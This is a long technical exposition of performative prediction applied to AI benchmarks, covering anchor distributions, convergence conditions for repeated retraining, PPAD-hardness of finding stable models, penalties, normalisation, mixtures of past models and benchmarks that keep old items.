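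Sometimes a false forecast is never tested. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict and falsely announces a terrible jam there. Everyone takes Route B, which the forecaster predicts well, and nobody finds out that Route A was clear. A benchmark would be open to the same manipulation if its curator used a model's own estimates of difficulty to choose its items.

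Their remedy is to estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and subtract that from the score, leaving only the gap between the forecast and the real probabilities. In the coin table this gap is 0 for the stable model, 0.0016 for the static one and 0.0044 for the optimal one, so exaggerated forecasts no longer score better. Estimating the randomness requires several outcomes under the same conditions. The method also cannot stop a developer from steering a benchmark towards easier questions. The answer to 7 × 8 involves no randomness, so there is nothing to subtract, and a test full of such questions still produces a low loss.

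### The case for an anchor

Suppose a benchmark's curator replaces its arithmetic section with harder questions as soon as a model solves more than 90% of it. Model A solves 91% of the old section, then 60% of the new one. Model B is weaker. It solves 89% of the old section and would have solved 55% of the new one, but it is still tested on the old section because it didn't pass 90%.

B has a lower performative risk than A, with 11% errors against 40%, but A does better on both sets of questions. A is also the stable choice, because B does not beat it on the harder test that A led to. A developer who cared only about performative risk would release B, or make A fail a few easy questions on purpose.

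To reward ability, then, an evaluator needs a third goal, low risk on an anchor distribution. This is a fixed set of cases, A₀, that the models under test do not alter and that stands for the ability the evaluator wants to measure:

R(θ, A₀) = the average loss of model θ on the anchor

A₀ does not depend on θ, so steering cannot lower this number. If the anchor is an equal mix of the old and new arithmetic questions, A solves 75.5% and B solves 72%, whatever the curator does next.

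Choosing by stability would also have led to the right model here, but stability can't replace an anchor. It is judged only on the data that have resulted, which may have drifted far from the ability in question. For example, a model can be stable because of its style if the reference answers have taken on that style.

Another option is to keep performative risk as the goal and add a penalty for data that the evaluator dislikes, such as a test that is too easy. Miller and colleagues show that this can work for a developer who seeks the performative optimum. But the penalty has no effect on a developer who just refits to the latest data, because it is the same for every model they might fit to those data. If developers retrain on a benchmark each year, a penalty on easy tests would therefore not change their models.

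Steering can be desirable. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen, which is its purpose. Likewise, if a spam filter is so good that spammers give up, its users are better off. Performative risk counts this in the filter's favor, while loss on a fixed archive of old spam would not. Performative risk is the sensible goal when people care about what happens with the model in use. It's a poor measure of ability when the data can become easier without anyone being better off, as with B's arithmetic test.

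The choice of anchor also favours some models over others. The static model beats the optimal one on the original coin because its developer fitted it to that coin, but an evaluator who expects the coin to keep following forecasts may not care about the original. Also, if an anchor's items leak into training data, a low risk on them no longer demonstrates the ability they stood for, even though the items haven't changed.

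## Whether repeated retraining settles when the benchmark reacts weakly

Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, but a developer who starts from another model may never reach a stable one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the data react weakly enough. Their theorem is about prediction in general, so applying it to a benchmark requires checking that the benchmark meets its conditions.

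### The convergence theorem

Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the data θ brings about. Repeated retraining sets θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), and a model θ is stable if G(θ) = θ.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the loss must be γ-strongly convex in θ. On every single case, the slope of the loss must rise by at least γ for each unit of θ, so the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola. Second, the loss must be β-smooth, so that the slope changes by at most β when the case z moves by one unit. The original theorem also limits how fast the slope changes with θ, but a shorter proof by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner does without this. Third, the distribution map must be ε-sensitive. For any two models θ and φ, it then follows that

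‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model θₛ, and after t rounds

‖θₜ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

In the summaries example, the loss is (z − θ)² and its slope is 2(θ − z), so γ and β are both 2. With ε = 0.2, the factor εβ/γ is 0.2. The developer's successive models are 25, 5, 1 and 0.2 words from the stable length, so each distance is a fifth of the one before.

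The road example has a factor of 0.5, so seven refits divide the first prediction's distance from the stable one by 2⁷ = 128, from 6.67 minutes to about three seconds. With a factor of 0.9, it would take 44 rounds to cut the distance a hundredfold, and with a factor of 0.99 it would take 459. If a benchmark has one round a year, its models could be certain to converge and still be far from the stable point after several decades.

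The size of the last change to the model limits how far it can still be from the stable model, even though that distance can't be measured before the stable model is found. If each retraining reduces the distance to at most q times its previous value, with q below 1, the remaining distance is at most q/(1 − q) times the last change. This limit equals the last change when q = 0.5 and is nine times the last change when q = 0.9.

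*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) points out that a developer can't make the factor εβ/γ smaller by choosing other units. If θ measures summary length in hundreds of words instead of words, ε rises from 0.2 to 20, but β rises from 2 to 200 and γ from 2 to 20,000, so the factor stays at 0.2. Researchers still use εβ/γ < 1 as their standard condition, for example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026).

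### Why the distance shrinks

The proof compares slopes. Suppose that there is only one parameter, and plot the average loss of every possible model on the data that φ brings about. The slope of this curve is zero at its lowest point, G(φ). Now plot the average loss on the data that θ brings about. This second curve has zero slope at G(θ), and strong convexity makes its slope change by at least γ per unit on the way from there to G(φ). At G(φ), the slopes of the two curves therefore differ by at least

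γ ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖

They can't differ by much, however, because both curves use the same loss and only the data are different. By sensitivity, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of data is at most ε‖θ − φ‖, and by smoothness each unit of that distance changes the average slope by at most β. The slopes therefore differ by at most

εβ ‖θ − φ‖

The lower limit can't exceed the upper one, so dividing both by γ gives the theorem's first inequality. The result depends on whether strong convexity, which keeps the two fits close, outweighs the shift in the data, which moves them apart. With many parameters, the same argument works for the slope in the direction from one fit to the other.

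Banach's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any rule that multiplies all distances by at most a fixed factor below 1, completes the proof. There can't be two stable models, because G would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. Retraining also converges, because each change is at most q times the previous one, so the changes add up to a finite distance.

### What goes wrong without each condition

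Perdomo and colleagues gave a counterexample for each condition. For strong convexity, let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be ε times the deployed model, where ε is positive. If the deployed model is 1, then y is ε and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. If the deployed model is −1, then y is −ε and the loss is lowest at θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is, even though θ = 0 is stable. This happens because the loss is linear in θ, so any nonzero slope puts the minimum at one end of the range.

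These swings can have almost no effect on the model's score. With ε = 0.001, the models 1 and −1 both have a performative risk of 0.001, and the stable model has a risk of 0. A leaderboard could likewise have a new winner every round because of differences too small to matter. The developer can stop the swings by adding a penalty of (γ/2)θ² to the loss, which supplies the missing curvature. With γ = 0.01, repeated retraining from 1 gives −0.1, then 0.01, and converges to 0.

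The counterexample showing that smoothness is needed uses a loss with a kink, where the slope jumps. A small change in the data can move the kink a long way, and the best fit moves with it. In one version with ε = 0.1, the best fit alternates between 2 and −5 as the model is retrained.

Retraining may never settle if the benchmark reacts too strongly. If the loss is squared error and the outcome is 1 + εθ with ε = 1, retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no model is stable. The theorem's limit on ε therefore can't be raised for all problems at once.

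Sensitivity can also fail because the reaction jumps, as in the earlier example where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 at a prediction of one half and retraining alternates between 1 and 0. Predictions of 0.49999 and 0.5 differ by 0.00001 but change the outcome by 1, so ε would have to be at least 100,000. Closer pairs require an even larger ε, so no finite value is enough. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give a real case in which schools offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

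A stable model can exist under much weaker conditions than those required for retraining to reach it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that at least one exists if the loss is continuous and convex, the parameters come from a closed and bounded set, and ε is finite, however large. The linear loss meets these conditions, but retraining still does not reach its stable model.

Retraining may still settle when a condition is broken, but it is no longer guaranteed to. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, a version of retraining that takes small steps converged for small values of ε, even though every value they tried was above the limit for their proof of convergence.

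### Small steps and limited samples

Developers of large models often update the model they have instead of fitting a new one from scratch. The simplest version is a single gradient step on the current data:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (the slope of R(θ, D(θₜ)) at θ = θₜ)

where η is the step size. In the summaries example with η = 0.1, the lengths are 100, 104, 107.4 and so on. The distance to 125 shrinks by a factor of 0.84 per step, against 0.2 for a full refit, so a hundredfold cut takes 27 steps instead of three refits.

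Perdomo and colleagues proved that gradient steps converge for ε below γ/(β + γ), and asked whether they also converge between that value and γ/β. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that, with a suitable step size, they converge for every ε below γ/β, and that above γ/β they fail on some problems. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this by comparing the slope computed on the current data, which the developer uses, with the slope computed on the data at the stable model. The two differ by at most εβ times the current model's distance from the stable model, and the second slope is at least γ times that distance. If εβ is smaller than γ, the error is therefore too small to reverse the direction of the step, and it shrinks as the model gets closer to the stable model.

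So far, the developer has known the whole distribution in each round. With only a sample, Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 analysis requires ε to be below γ/(2β), and the number of cases per round has to grow like

(1/(εr))ᵐ

where r is how close the developer wants to get to the stable model and m is the number of features that describe a case. This leaves out constants and a logarithm. If εr is 0.1, the formula gives 10 cases for one feature, 1,000 for three and 10 billion for ten. The number explodes because the proof requires a sample that resembles the whole distribution in Wasserstein distance. Dividing each feature into ten bands gives 10ᵐ boxes, and the sample needs roughly the right share of cases in every region of this space. A test question written in ordinary language would have far more than ten features.

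The formula also requires more data as the reaction gets weaker, and an infinite amount when ε is 0. That last case is ordinary machine learning, which works with finite samples, so the requirement must come from the method of proof. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided it by tracking only the noise in the slope, whose variance they assumed was limited. In their analysis, a developer can converge with one new case per step. Farina and Perdomo later found that moderate sample sizes are also enough for full refits when the developer deploys a random mixture of past models.

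### When to deploy

A developer who updates a model on one case at a time can release it after every update, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call greedy deploy, or after many updates, which they call lazy deploy. Greedy deploy changes the data at every step. With lazy deploy, the developer makes many updates using cases from the same distribution before each release, which comes close to a full refit.

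Both strategies converge if ε is below γ/β, but lazy deployment needs more cases and fewer deployments. Leaving out constants, greedy deployment takes about 100 cases and 100 deployments to reach an average squared distance of 0.01 from the stable model. A lazy developer who collects k² cases after the k-th deployment needs about 1,000 cases but only 10 deployments. Waiting therefore makes sense if data are cheap and each release is expensive or forces people to adapt. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also proposes using mixtures of models to reduce the number of releases.

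A stronger reaction slows greedy deployment, because the curvature that pulls the model towards the stable point is effectively γ − εβ. If εβ/γ is 0.9, only a tenth of the original curvature is left. Under lazy deployment, the data don't change between releases, so the private fitting is as fast as it would be without any reaction. In simulations where the model had to estimate an average that moved with its own estimate, greedy deployment did better under weak reactions and lazy deployment did better under strong ones.

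A published round is the closest thing a benchmark has to a deployment. A yearly competition resembles lazy deployment, since developers can fit and compare many models before the test changes. A live leaderboard that picks new items after every submission is closer to greedy deployment. The comparison is loose because benchmark organisers set the schedule while developers fit the models. A longer wait between rounds also leaves more time for outside changes, which the analysis doesn't include.

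### Neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the 2020 theorem doesn't cover it. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how differently two networks behave, because swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters without changing the network's outputs.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) compares models by their predictions. It defines the distance between two models f and f′ as the square root of the average squared difference between their predictions on the starting data. The loss must be strongly convex in the prediction. Squared error meets this condition even when a neural network makes the prediction.

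They also measure changes in the data differently, by the chi-squared divergence. For each kind of case, this takes the change in its share of the data, squares it, divides by the old share, and adds up the results. If a test goes from half arithmetic and half reading to 40% arithmetic and 60% reading, the divergence is 0.1²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 0.04. The new sensitivity, written ε′ here to keep it apart from ε, requires the divergence to be at most ε′ times the squared distance between the models. Retraining then converges to a single set of predictions if

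√(Kε′) × M/γ < 1

where M is the steepest slope of the loss in the prediction, and K limits how much rarer a kind of case can become than it was at the start.

The chi-squared divergence is infinite if the new data contain a kind of case that was absent before. The theorem therefore does not cover a curator who adds a new type of question or a spammer who invents a new trick. Mofakhami and colleagues showed that the theorem fails if the Wasserstein distance, which allows new cases, replaces the chi-squared divergence. In their counterexample, the model multiplies its input by a number a, and the input moves in proportion to the deployed model's a. After rescaling, the loss is lowest when the old a times the new a is 3.75. Retraining from a = 1.5 therefore gives a = 2.5, then 1.5 again, and never settles, however small the Wasserstein sensitivity is.

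The map in which rejected bank customers swap some of their features meets the new conditions, as long as some of the swapping happens whatever the model predicts. If each case has at least a probability δ of being redrawn, and the model's prediction adds to that probability, the factor is (1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 when δ is more than half. For a benchmark, this would mean that the curator redraws more than half of the items regardless of how the models do. A curator who replaces only the solved items does not meet the conditions.

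This result assumes that the average of any two available models is also an available model, which isn't true of networks of a fixed size. For these networks, Mofakhami and colleagues proved that retraining gets close to a stable model if the network can approximate the ideal predictions well and δ is above two thirds. A small network behaved as predicted on credit data with a simulated reaction. Both theorems assume that each refit finds the best possible network, which real training doesn't guarantee.

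Keeping old data can help retraining settle. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that a developer who fits to the average of the last two rounds can converge with a factor of up to about 1.155 when K is close to 1. Mixing last year's benchmark items with this year's might similarly add some stability if model developers train on both.

### Which conditions a benchmark can meet

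Most benchmarks mark each item as pass or fail, and the resulting loss is not strongly convex. It also jumps wherever the model's answer changes between right and wrong, so it isn't smooth for any finite β.

The theorem is about the loss developers use to fit their models, which is usually smoother. But the two most common choices, squared error and log loss, don't fully meet its conditions either. Farina and Perdomo point out that, without an added penalty, these losses are not strongly convex on each case. In a linear model, the loss on a single case depends only on one weighted sum of its features, and many sets of weights give the same sum. Adding a penalty solves this for linear models, but the limit on ε can then be very low. For the penalised loss in the credit-scoring simulation, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculated γ/β as about 0.011, whereas it is 1 in the summaries example.

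Measuring sensitivity by predictions suits benchmarks better, but Mofakhami and colleagues concede that people often react to decisions based on predictions, and they leave that case open. A curator who looks at passes and fails is reacting to something like a decision, and a tiny change in a prediction can turn a fail into a pass.

A simpler check works for a short list of models with pass/fail scores. The total variation distance between two versions of a test is the largest difference they can show in the probability of any event, such as a given model passing. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses this distance to define sensitivity because it covers all events at once, and it does not require a distance between test items. If the curator replaces 2% of the items, no model's pass rate can change by more than 2 points. A winner that was more than 4 points ahead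 of every rival therefore stays ahead on the new version and is stable among the models on the list. The check stops being useful when somebody enters a better model.

The condition on ε is hard to verify for any benchmark, since nobody has recorded a full distribution map from real deployments. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) gives some idea of what ε depends on. For a traffic app, ε grows with the number of users, and when people game a model, it grows with how easily they can alter their features. The benchmark equivalents might be the share of items a curator is willing to replace and how easily an attacker can reword a message.

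Past versions of a benchmark can give only a lower bound on ε. Suppose 10% of the items changed between two versions, and the models behind those versions disagreed on 40% of a fixed set of questions. If the models caused the whole change, the sensitivity in these units is at least 0.25. It could be much higher, because ε is the maximum over all pairs of models and most pairs were never tested. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) gives methods that don't require ε in advance, but they search for the performative optimum and have to deploy models to learn how the data change in response.

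Organisers can also look for signs that retraining is not settling. If the theorem's conditions hold and the factor is below 1, each change to the model is smaller than the last. If a refit changes the model more than the previous refit did, then the reaction is too strong, another condition has failed, or something other than the model changed the data. Shrinking changes are weaker evidence of convergence, because developers also change their models less when they run out of money or lose interest in the benchmark.

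## What repeated retraining does when the benchmark reacts strongly

When the factor εβ/γ is above 1, repeated retraining can move further from a stable model each round instead of closer. Other methods are also unlikely to find a stable model quickly in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-complete even when the factor is only slightly above 1. This means that it belongs to a group of equally hard problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

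### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. One example is the search for a room with no way out in a building with a huge number of rooms and one-way doors, where each room has at most one door in and at most one door out. Someone who starts in a room with no door in can never return to a room they have visited, so they must eventually reach a room with no way out. But they may have to pass through 2¹⁰⁰ rooms first, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such building. A problem in this class is PPAD-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all the others. "Fast" here means that the running time grows like a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially.

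Computing the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees is also PPAD-complete. The 1954 papers used that theorem to show that a correct public forecast exists, so their reply to Morgenstern gives no bound on how long finding it might take.

Computer scientists believe that PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithm, but they haven't proved it. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick solution. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI's models produced for its October 2026 release helps settle whether P equals NP.

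The proof turns other hard problems into questions about stable models. Take any continuous rule T that turns one list of numbers into another, and suppose that deploying model x always produces the single case

z = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

where λ is a small positive number. With squared error, the best fit to this case is z itself, so x is stable exactly when T(x) = x. A fast method for finding stable models would therefore find the fixed points of T as well. The sensitivity ε is barely above 1, because the data mostly copy the model. A smaller λ brings ε even closer to 1, but it also makes an unstable model harder to tell from a stable one, so the developer has to work more precisely.

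The result therefore depends on a tolerance τ, roughly how much better another model may do before the developer stops calling the deployed one stable. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is hard even when the factor εβ/γ is at most 1 + τ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for τ = 0.001.

Finding a stable model can be hard even when the loss is squared error, the data shift linearly with the parameters, and each parameter lies between 0 and 1. If the parameters had no limits, the developer could usually find the stable model by solving a set of linear equations. But with the limits, some parameters end up at 0 or 1, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

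Anagnostides and colleagues also have a result that doesn't rest on any unproved assumption. If a developer can learn about the reaction only by trying a model and seeing what the best refit would be, the number of tries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters, whatever method the developer uses. On a benchmark, each try could take a whole round.

Retraining can fail when the factor is exactly 1 or very slightly above 1. For example, if the correct answer is always the negative of the model's answer, a developer who starts at 5 will alternate between 5 and −5 and never reach the stable answer, 0. Fast algorithms for finding a stable answer still exist at these factors.

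These are all worst-case results about problems with many parameters, so they don't show that any particular benchmark is hard to stabilise. They also don't settle whether stable models are hard to find in the standard model of gaming, where rewording messages takes spammers effort. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that finding them may be easier there. They did prove a hardness result for that setting. A developer who tries to lower performative risk by changing the filter's verdict on one message at a time probably has no fast way to reach a filter that no single change would improve.

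### A penalty on large answers

A developer can always bring the factor below 1 by adding a penalty to the loss, which raises γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the penalty may also remove the stable models worth finding. Hardt studied a case where one can calculate exactly what remains.

The case is the earlier one-number benchmark, where the correct answer is on average s + b·f, extended to any number of questions. Hardt calls s, the part that doesn't depend on the model, the stable signal. The developer now minimises the average of

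(a − y)² + δa²

where a is the model's new answer, y is the correct answer, and δ is the size of the penalty (in the last section, δ was a probability of redrawing cases). Let m = s + b·fₜ be the average correct answer to one question after model fₜ. The slope of the average loss in a is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero at a = m/(1 + δ). The update rule is therefore

fₜ₊₁ = (s + b·fₜ) / (1 + δ)

The answer that reproduces itself is

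s / (1 + δ − b)

and each round multiplies the distance to it by b/(1 + δ). Unless the developer happens to start there, retraining converges exactly when |b| is below 1 + δ.

The table shows the one-number benchmark with s = 10 and a first answer of 0.

| b | δ | Next four answers | Where they settle | Correct answer at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.88 | Nowhere | – |
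| −1.2 | 0.5 | 6.67, 1.33, 5.6, 2.19 | 3.70 | 5.56 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Nowhere | – |
| 1.5 | 1 | 5, 8.75, 11.56, 13.67 | 20 | 40 |

With b = −1.2 and no penalty, the swings get wider each round. (A traffic delay can't fall below zero, so on the earlier road the predictions would alternate between 10 and 0.) There is a stable answer, 10/2.2 ≈ 4.55, but retraining moves away from it. With a penalty of δ = 0.5, retraining settles at 3.70, but the correct answer at that point is 5.56. In general, the penalised model settles on an answer that is too low by δ times that answer.

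A larger penalty δ makes retraining converge in fewer rounds, but to a smaller value. Retraining takes 21 rounds to cut the distance to its end point a hundredfold when δ = 0.5, and six when δ = 2. With δ = 2, it settles at 2.38.

When feedback is positive, with b = 1.5, the only stable answer without a penalty is 10/(1 − 1.5) = −20. If the model answers −20, the correct answer is 10 − 30 = −20. But retraining from 0 moves the answer upward, away from −20, and it grows without limit. With δ = 1, retraining from 0 settles at 20, where the correct answer is 40. The squared error is 0 at −20 and 400 at 20, but only 20 has the same sign as s.

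The sign matters more when there are several questions, because the wrong sign reverses their ranking. Suppose three questions have b = 1.5 and values of s of 10, 20 and −5. The penalised answers are 20, 40 and −10, which are in the right order. The unpenalised stable answers are −20, −40 and 10, which are in reverse order. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. This conclusion requires b to be the same for every question. If one question has s = 10 and b = 1.5 and another has s = 15 and b = 0, then δ = 1 gives answers of 20 and 7.5, so the question with the weaker signal gets the higher answer.

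A developer who knows b can undo the distortion by multiplying the penalised answer by (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b), unless b is 1. This turns 3.70 back into 4.55, and 20 into −20. If b is positive, the developer can also set δ = b, which makes retraining settle at s. Developers can sometimes estimate b from successive rounds. Without an estimate, they can't tell how much of the answer comes from s and how much from the feedback and the penalty.

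Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on how prominently it displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining eventually settles on the item's quality. If we read this as b = 0.9, retraining converges without a penalty, but slowly.

The same update rule, without the penalty, also covers yes/no answers if the developer uses log loss and the feedback acts on the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". For example, if the log-odds of "yes" are 1 − 0.5f when the model predicts log-odds of f, retraining settles at f = 2/3, a 66% chance of "yes".

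The hardness result is consistent with this because Hardt assumes a linear reaction with no limits on the answers, and the penalty changes which models count as stable. On a public benchmark, the penalty would also have to be part of the official score. Otherwise, when the penalised model's answer is 3.70, a rival can refit without the penalty, submit 5.56 and win the next round. If every developer does the same, the swings return.

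### Keeping the ranking and discarding the scale

If only the relative sizes of a model's answers matter, as in a ranking of videos, the developer can control strong feedback without a penalty by normalising the answers. After each refit, they divide all the answers by the same number, chosen so that the squares add up to 1, and deploy the result.

Suppose two videos have s = 4 and s = 3, b = 5, and the first model gives all its weight to the worse video, so its answers are 0 and 1. Plain retraining gives (4, 8), then (24, 43), then (124, 218). The answers grow without limit, and the worse video always stays ahead. With normalisation, the refitted answers in the first round are also (4, 8), but the developer deploys (0.45, 0.89). The next deployed answers are (0.64, 0.77) and (0.73, 0.69), so the better video is ahead after three rounds. The answers converge to (0.8, 0.6), which are in the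 same proportion as 4 and 3.

Hardt proved that this works for any positive b that is the same for all items, unless the starting answers point in exactly the opposite direction to the signal. If φ is the angle between the deployed answers and the signal, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most

b / (S + b)

where S is the length of the signal, which is 5 here because 4² + 3² = 5². The factor is therefore one half. With b = 20 it would be 0.8, and the better video would take nine rounds to get ahead.

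The theorem doesn't cover negative feedback, which curators and attackers often cause. With a single question, normalisation leaves only the sign, so the deployed answer is either 1 or −1. If s = 10 and b = −12, deploying 1 leads to a refit of −2 and deploying −1 leads to a refit of 22, so the sign changes every round.

### Mixtures of past models

Farina and Perdomo drop the requirement that the developer end up with a single model. Instead, the developer keeps the models from rounds 1 to T and draws one of them at random, with equal chances, each time a prediction is needed. This even mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture brings about:

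the average of R(θₜ, D(θₜ)) over the T models ≤ the average of R(θ, D(θₜ)) over the same T models, for every θ

On the left, each model is evaluated on the data it brought about, while on the right a single challenger θ is evaluated on all of those data pooled together. With a tolerance τ, the left side may exceed the right by up to τ.

Their theorem uses regret, a standard measure of how well someone makes repeated decisions. If the developer deploys θₜ in round t and then sees case zₜ, the regret after T rounds is

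[ℓ(z₁; θ₁) + … + ℓ(z_T; θ_T)] − the lowest total loss that any single θ would have had on the same cases

A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the regret per round goes to zero. It has to guarantee this for every sequence of cases, even when an opponent picks each case after seeing the model.

Plain retraining doesn't meet this standard. In the earlier example where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 at a forecast of one half, its forecasts are always wrong, with a squared loss of 1 per round. A constant forecast of one half would have lost 0.25 per round on the same outcomes, so the regret stays at 0.75 per round.

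If the developer instead refits to all past rounds together, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. They approach one half, and the loss per round approaches 0.25. With enough rounds, an even mixture over these forecasts comes as close to stability as the developer likes, although no single forecast is stable.

Farina and Perdomo proved that this holds for every distribution map, including maps that jump. The even mixture of the models produced by any no-regret algorithm is stable, on average over the random cases, with a tolerance of

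regret after T rounds / T

The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary challenger θ. The gap in each round is θₜ's expected loss minus θ's, both measured on the data that θₜ brought about. The mixture's shortfall against θ is the average of this gap over all rounds. The developer sees only one case per round, and the gap on that case may be larger or smaller than expected. These deviations average out to zero because the developer chose θₜ before the case was drawn. That leaves the average gap on the observed cases, which is at most the regret divided by T. The proof does not depend on the size or smoothness of the reaction, because the regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who reacts in the worst possible way.

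For convex losses, the tolerance shrinks like 1/√T if the developer updates the model by gradient steps of the right size. For strongly convex losses, it shrinks like (log T)/T with either gradient steps or refitting to all past cases. A more elaborate algorithm achieves about the same rate for squared error and log loss, even where they aren't strongly convex on each case. Ignoring constants, reaching a tolerance of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the 1/√T rate and about 650 at the (log T)/T rate.

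Developers can get there in fewer rounds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* describes a method that needs about d log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and τ is the tolerance. From each deployment, the developer learns in which direction the loss slopes on the resulting data and can rule out part of the remaining space of models. After ruling out enough of it, the developer computes how often to use each model. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments, again ignoring constants. When the tolerance is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. The method could suit a company that releases a small model every week, but 46 deployments would take 46 years on a yearly benchmark, and language models, with billions of parameters, would need far more.

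The same paper links these mixtures to the older theory by showing that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of all the models in the method's mixture to get one stable model. Averaging is not guaranteed to work above 1. If it always did, it would give a fast way to solve the problems that Anagnostides and colleagues proved to be hard.

For the one-number benchmark with b = −1.2, refitting to all past rounds is enough on its own to make retraining converge. The first six answers are 0, 10, 4, 4.4, 4.48 and 4.51, and they approach 4.55, the stable answer that plain retraining moved away from. Unlike the penalty, this method leaves no error at the end. Each new round has less weight in the pool than the one before, so the swings die out.

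### What a stable mixture means for a benchmark

A sequence of yearly winners can be treated as a mixture, with each winner scored on the test it led to. If this mixture is stable, no single model would have had a lower average loss on all of those tests pooled than the winners did. Farina and Perdomo proved their theorem for prediction in general, and several of its conditions are doubtful for benchmarks.

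One condition is that the loss is convex. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gives an example with a non-convex loss in which every mixture loses to some challenger by at least a quarter of a point. Pass/fail scoring can cause the same problem. Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and the curator always replaces the test with items that the latest model fails and the other one solves. Every mixture of A and B then fails every item, and none is stable. For example, if the items from an even mixture are pooled, A alone would solve the half aimed at B.

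The theorem also assumes that every model was available from the start. In AI, this year's best model often didn't exist last year, and it may well beat all the earlier winners on the pooled tests. If it does, the old mixture is no longer stable.

Organisers can check for stability without knowing how developers trained their models. They can run each candidate on all the past tests and compare its average loss with the winners' average loss on their own rounds. A candidate that trained on the old items would have an unfair advantage.

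A stable mixture can also perform badly. If the one-number benchmark with b = 1.5 only allows answers between −100 and 100, a developer who starts at 0 and refits to all past rounds gradually moves up to 100 and stays there. The correct answer is then 160, and 100 is stable because it is the closest allowed answer. Its squared loss is 60² = 3,600, the highest performative risk of any allowed answer, whereas −20 would have had a loss of 0.

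An evaluator who wants to measure ability would use an anchor distribution instead. If the anchor is the question as it stood before any model influenced it, the correct answer is s = 10. An answer of 100 then has a squared loss of 8,100, while the developer's first answer, 0, has a loss of 100. Repeated refitting made the model stable but much worse at the original question.

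## Benchmarks with memory, outside change and several developers

The convergence and hardness results for single models assume that one developer's latest model determines the data. Real benchmarks keep old items, change for reasons unrelated to any model, and receive entries from many companies. Researchers have extended the theory to all three cases, but with lenders, online platforms and navigation apps in mind, so applying the extensions to benchmarks is again an extrapolation.

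### Tests that keep old items

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr. It gives the new data as a function of both the old data and the deployed model:

Dₜ = Tr(Dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

The developer then fits θₜ₊₁ to Dₜ. For a benchmark, Dₜ₋₁ could be last year's test, from which the curator keeps some items.

With memory, the data can go on changing while the model stays the same, so a model can't be stable by itself. Brown and colleagues define a stable pair, which consists of a distribution Dₛ and a model θₛ such that

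Tr(Dₛ; θₛ) = Dₛ

θₛ = the θ with the lowest R(θ, Dₛ)

The first line means that deploying θₛ leaves the data as they are, and the second that refitting leaves the model as it is.

Their convergence condition uses a joint sensitivity, written κ here to keep it apart from ε. If two situations differ in their old data, their models or both, the new data may differ by at most κ times the sum of the two differences. As in the 2020 proof, refitting then moves the model by at most β/γ times the difference in the new data. Each round therefore multiplies the total difference, data and model together, by at most κ(1 + β/γ), and retraining converges to a unique stable pair if

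κ(1 + β/γ) < 1

When β = γ, κ must be below one half, whereas the memoryless theorem allows an ε of up to 1. Brown and colleagues show that this stricter limit is necessary with an example in which the loss is squared error and the new outcome is 1 + κ × (old outcome) + κ × (model's answer). The model's answer equals the old outcome because the developer has just fitted the model to it, so the change from one round to the next is multiplied by 2κ each time. With κ = 0.6, the answers are 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing. Without the old outcome in the formula, they would settle at 2.5.

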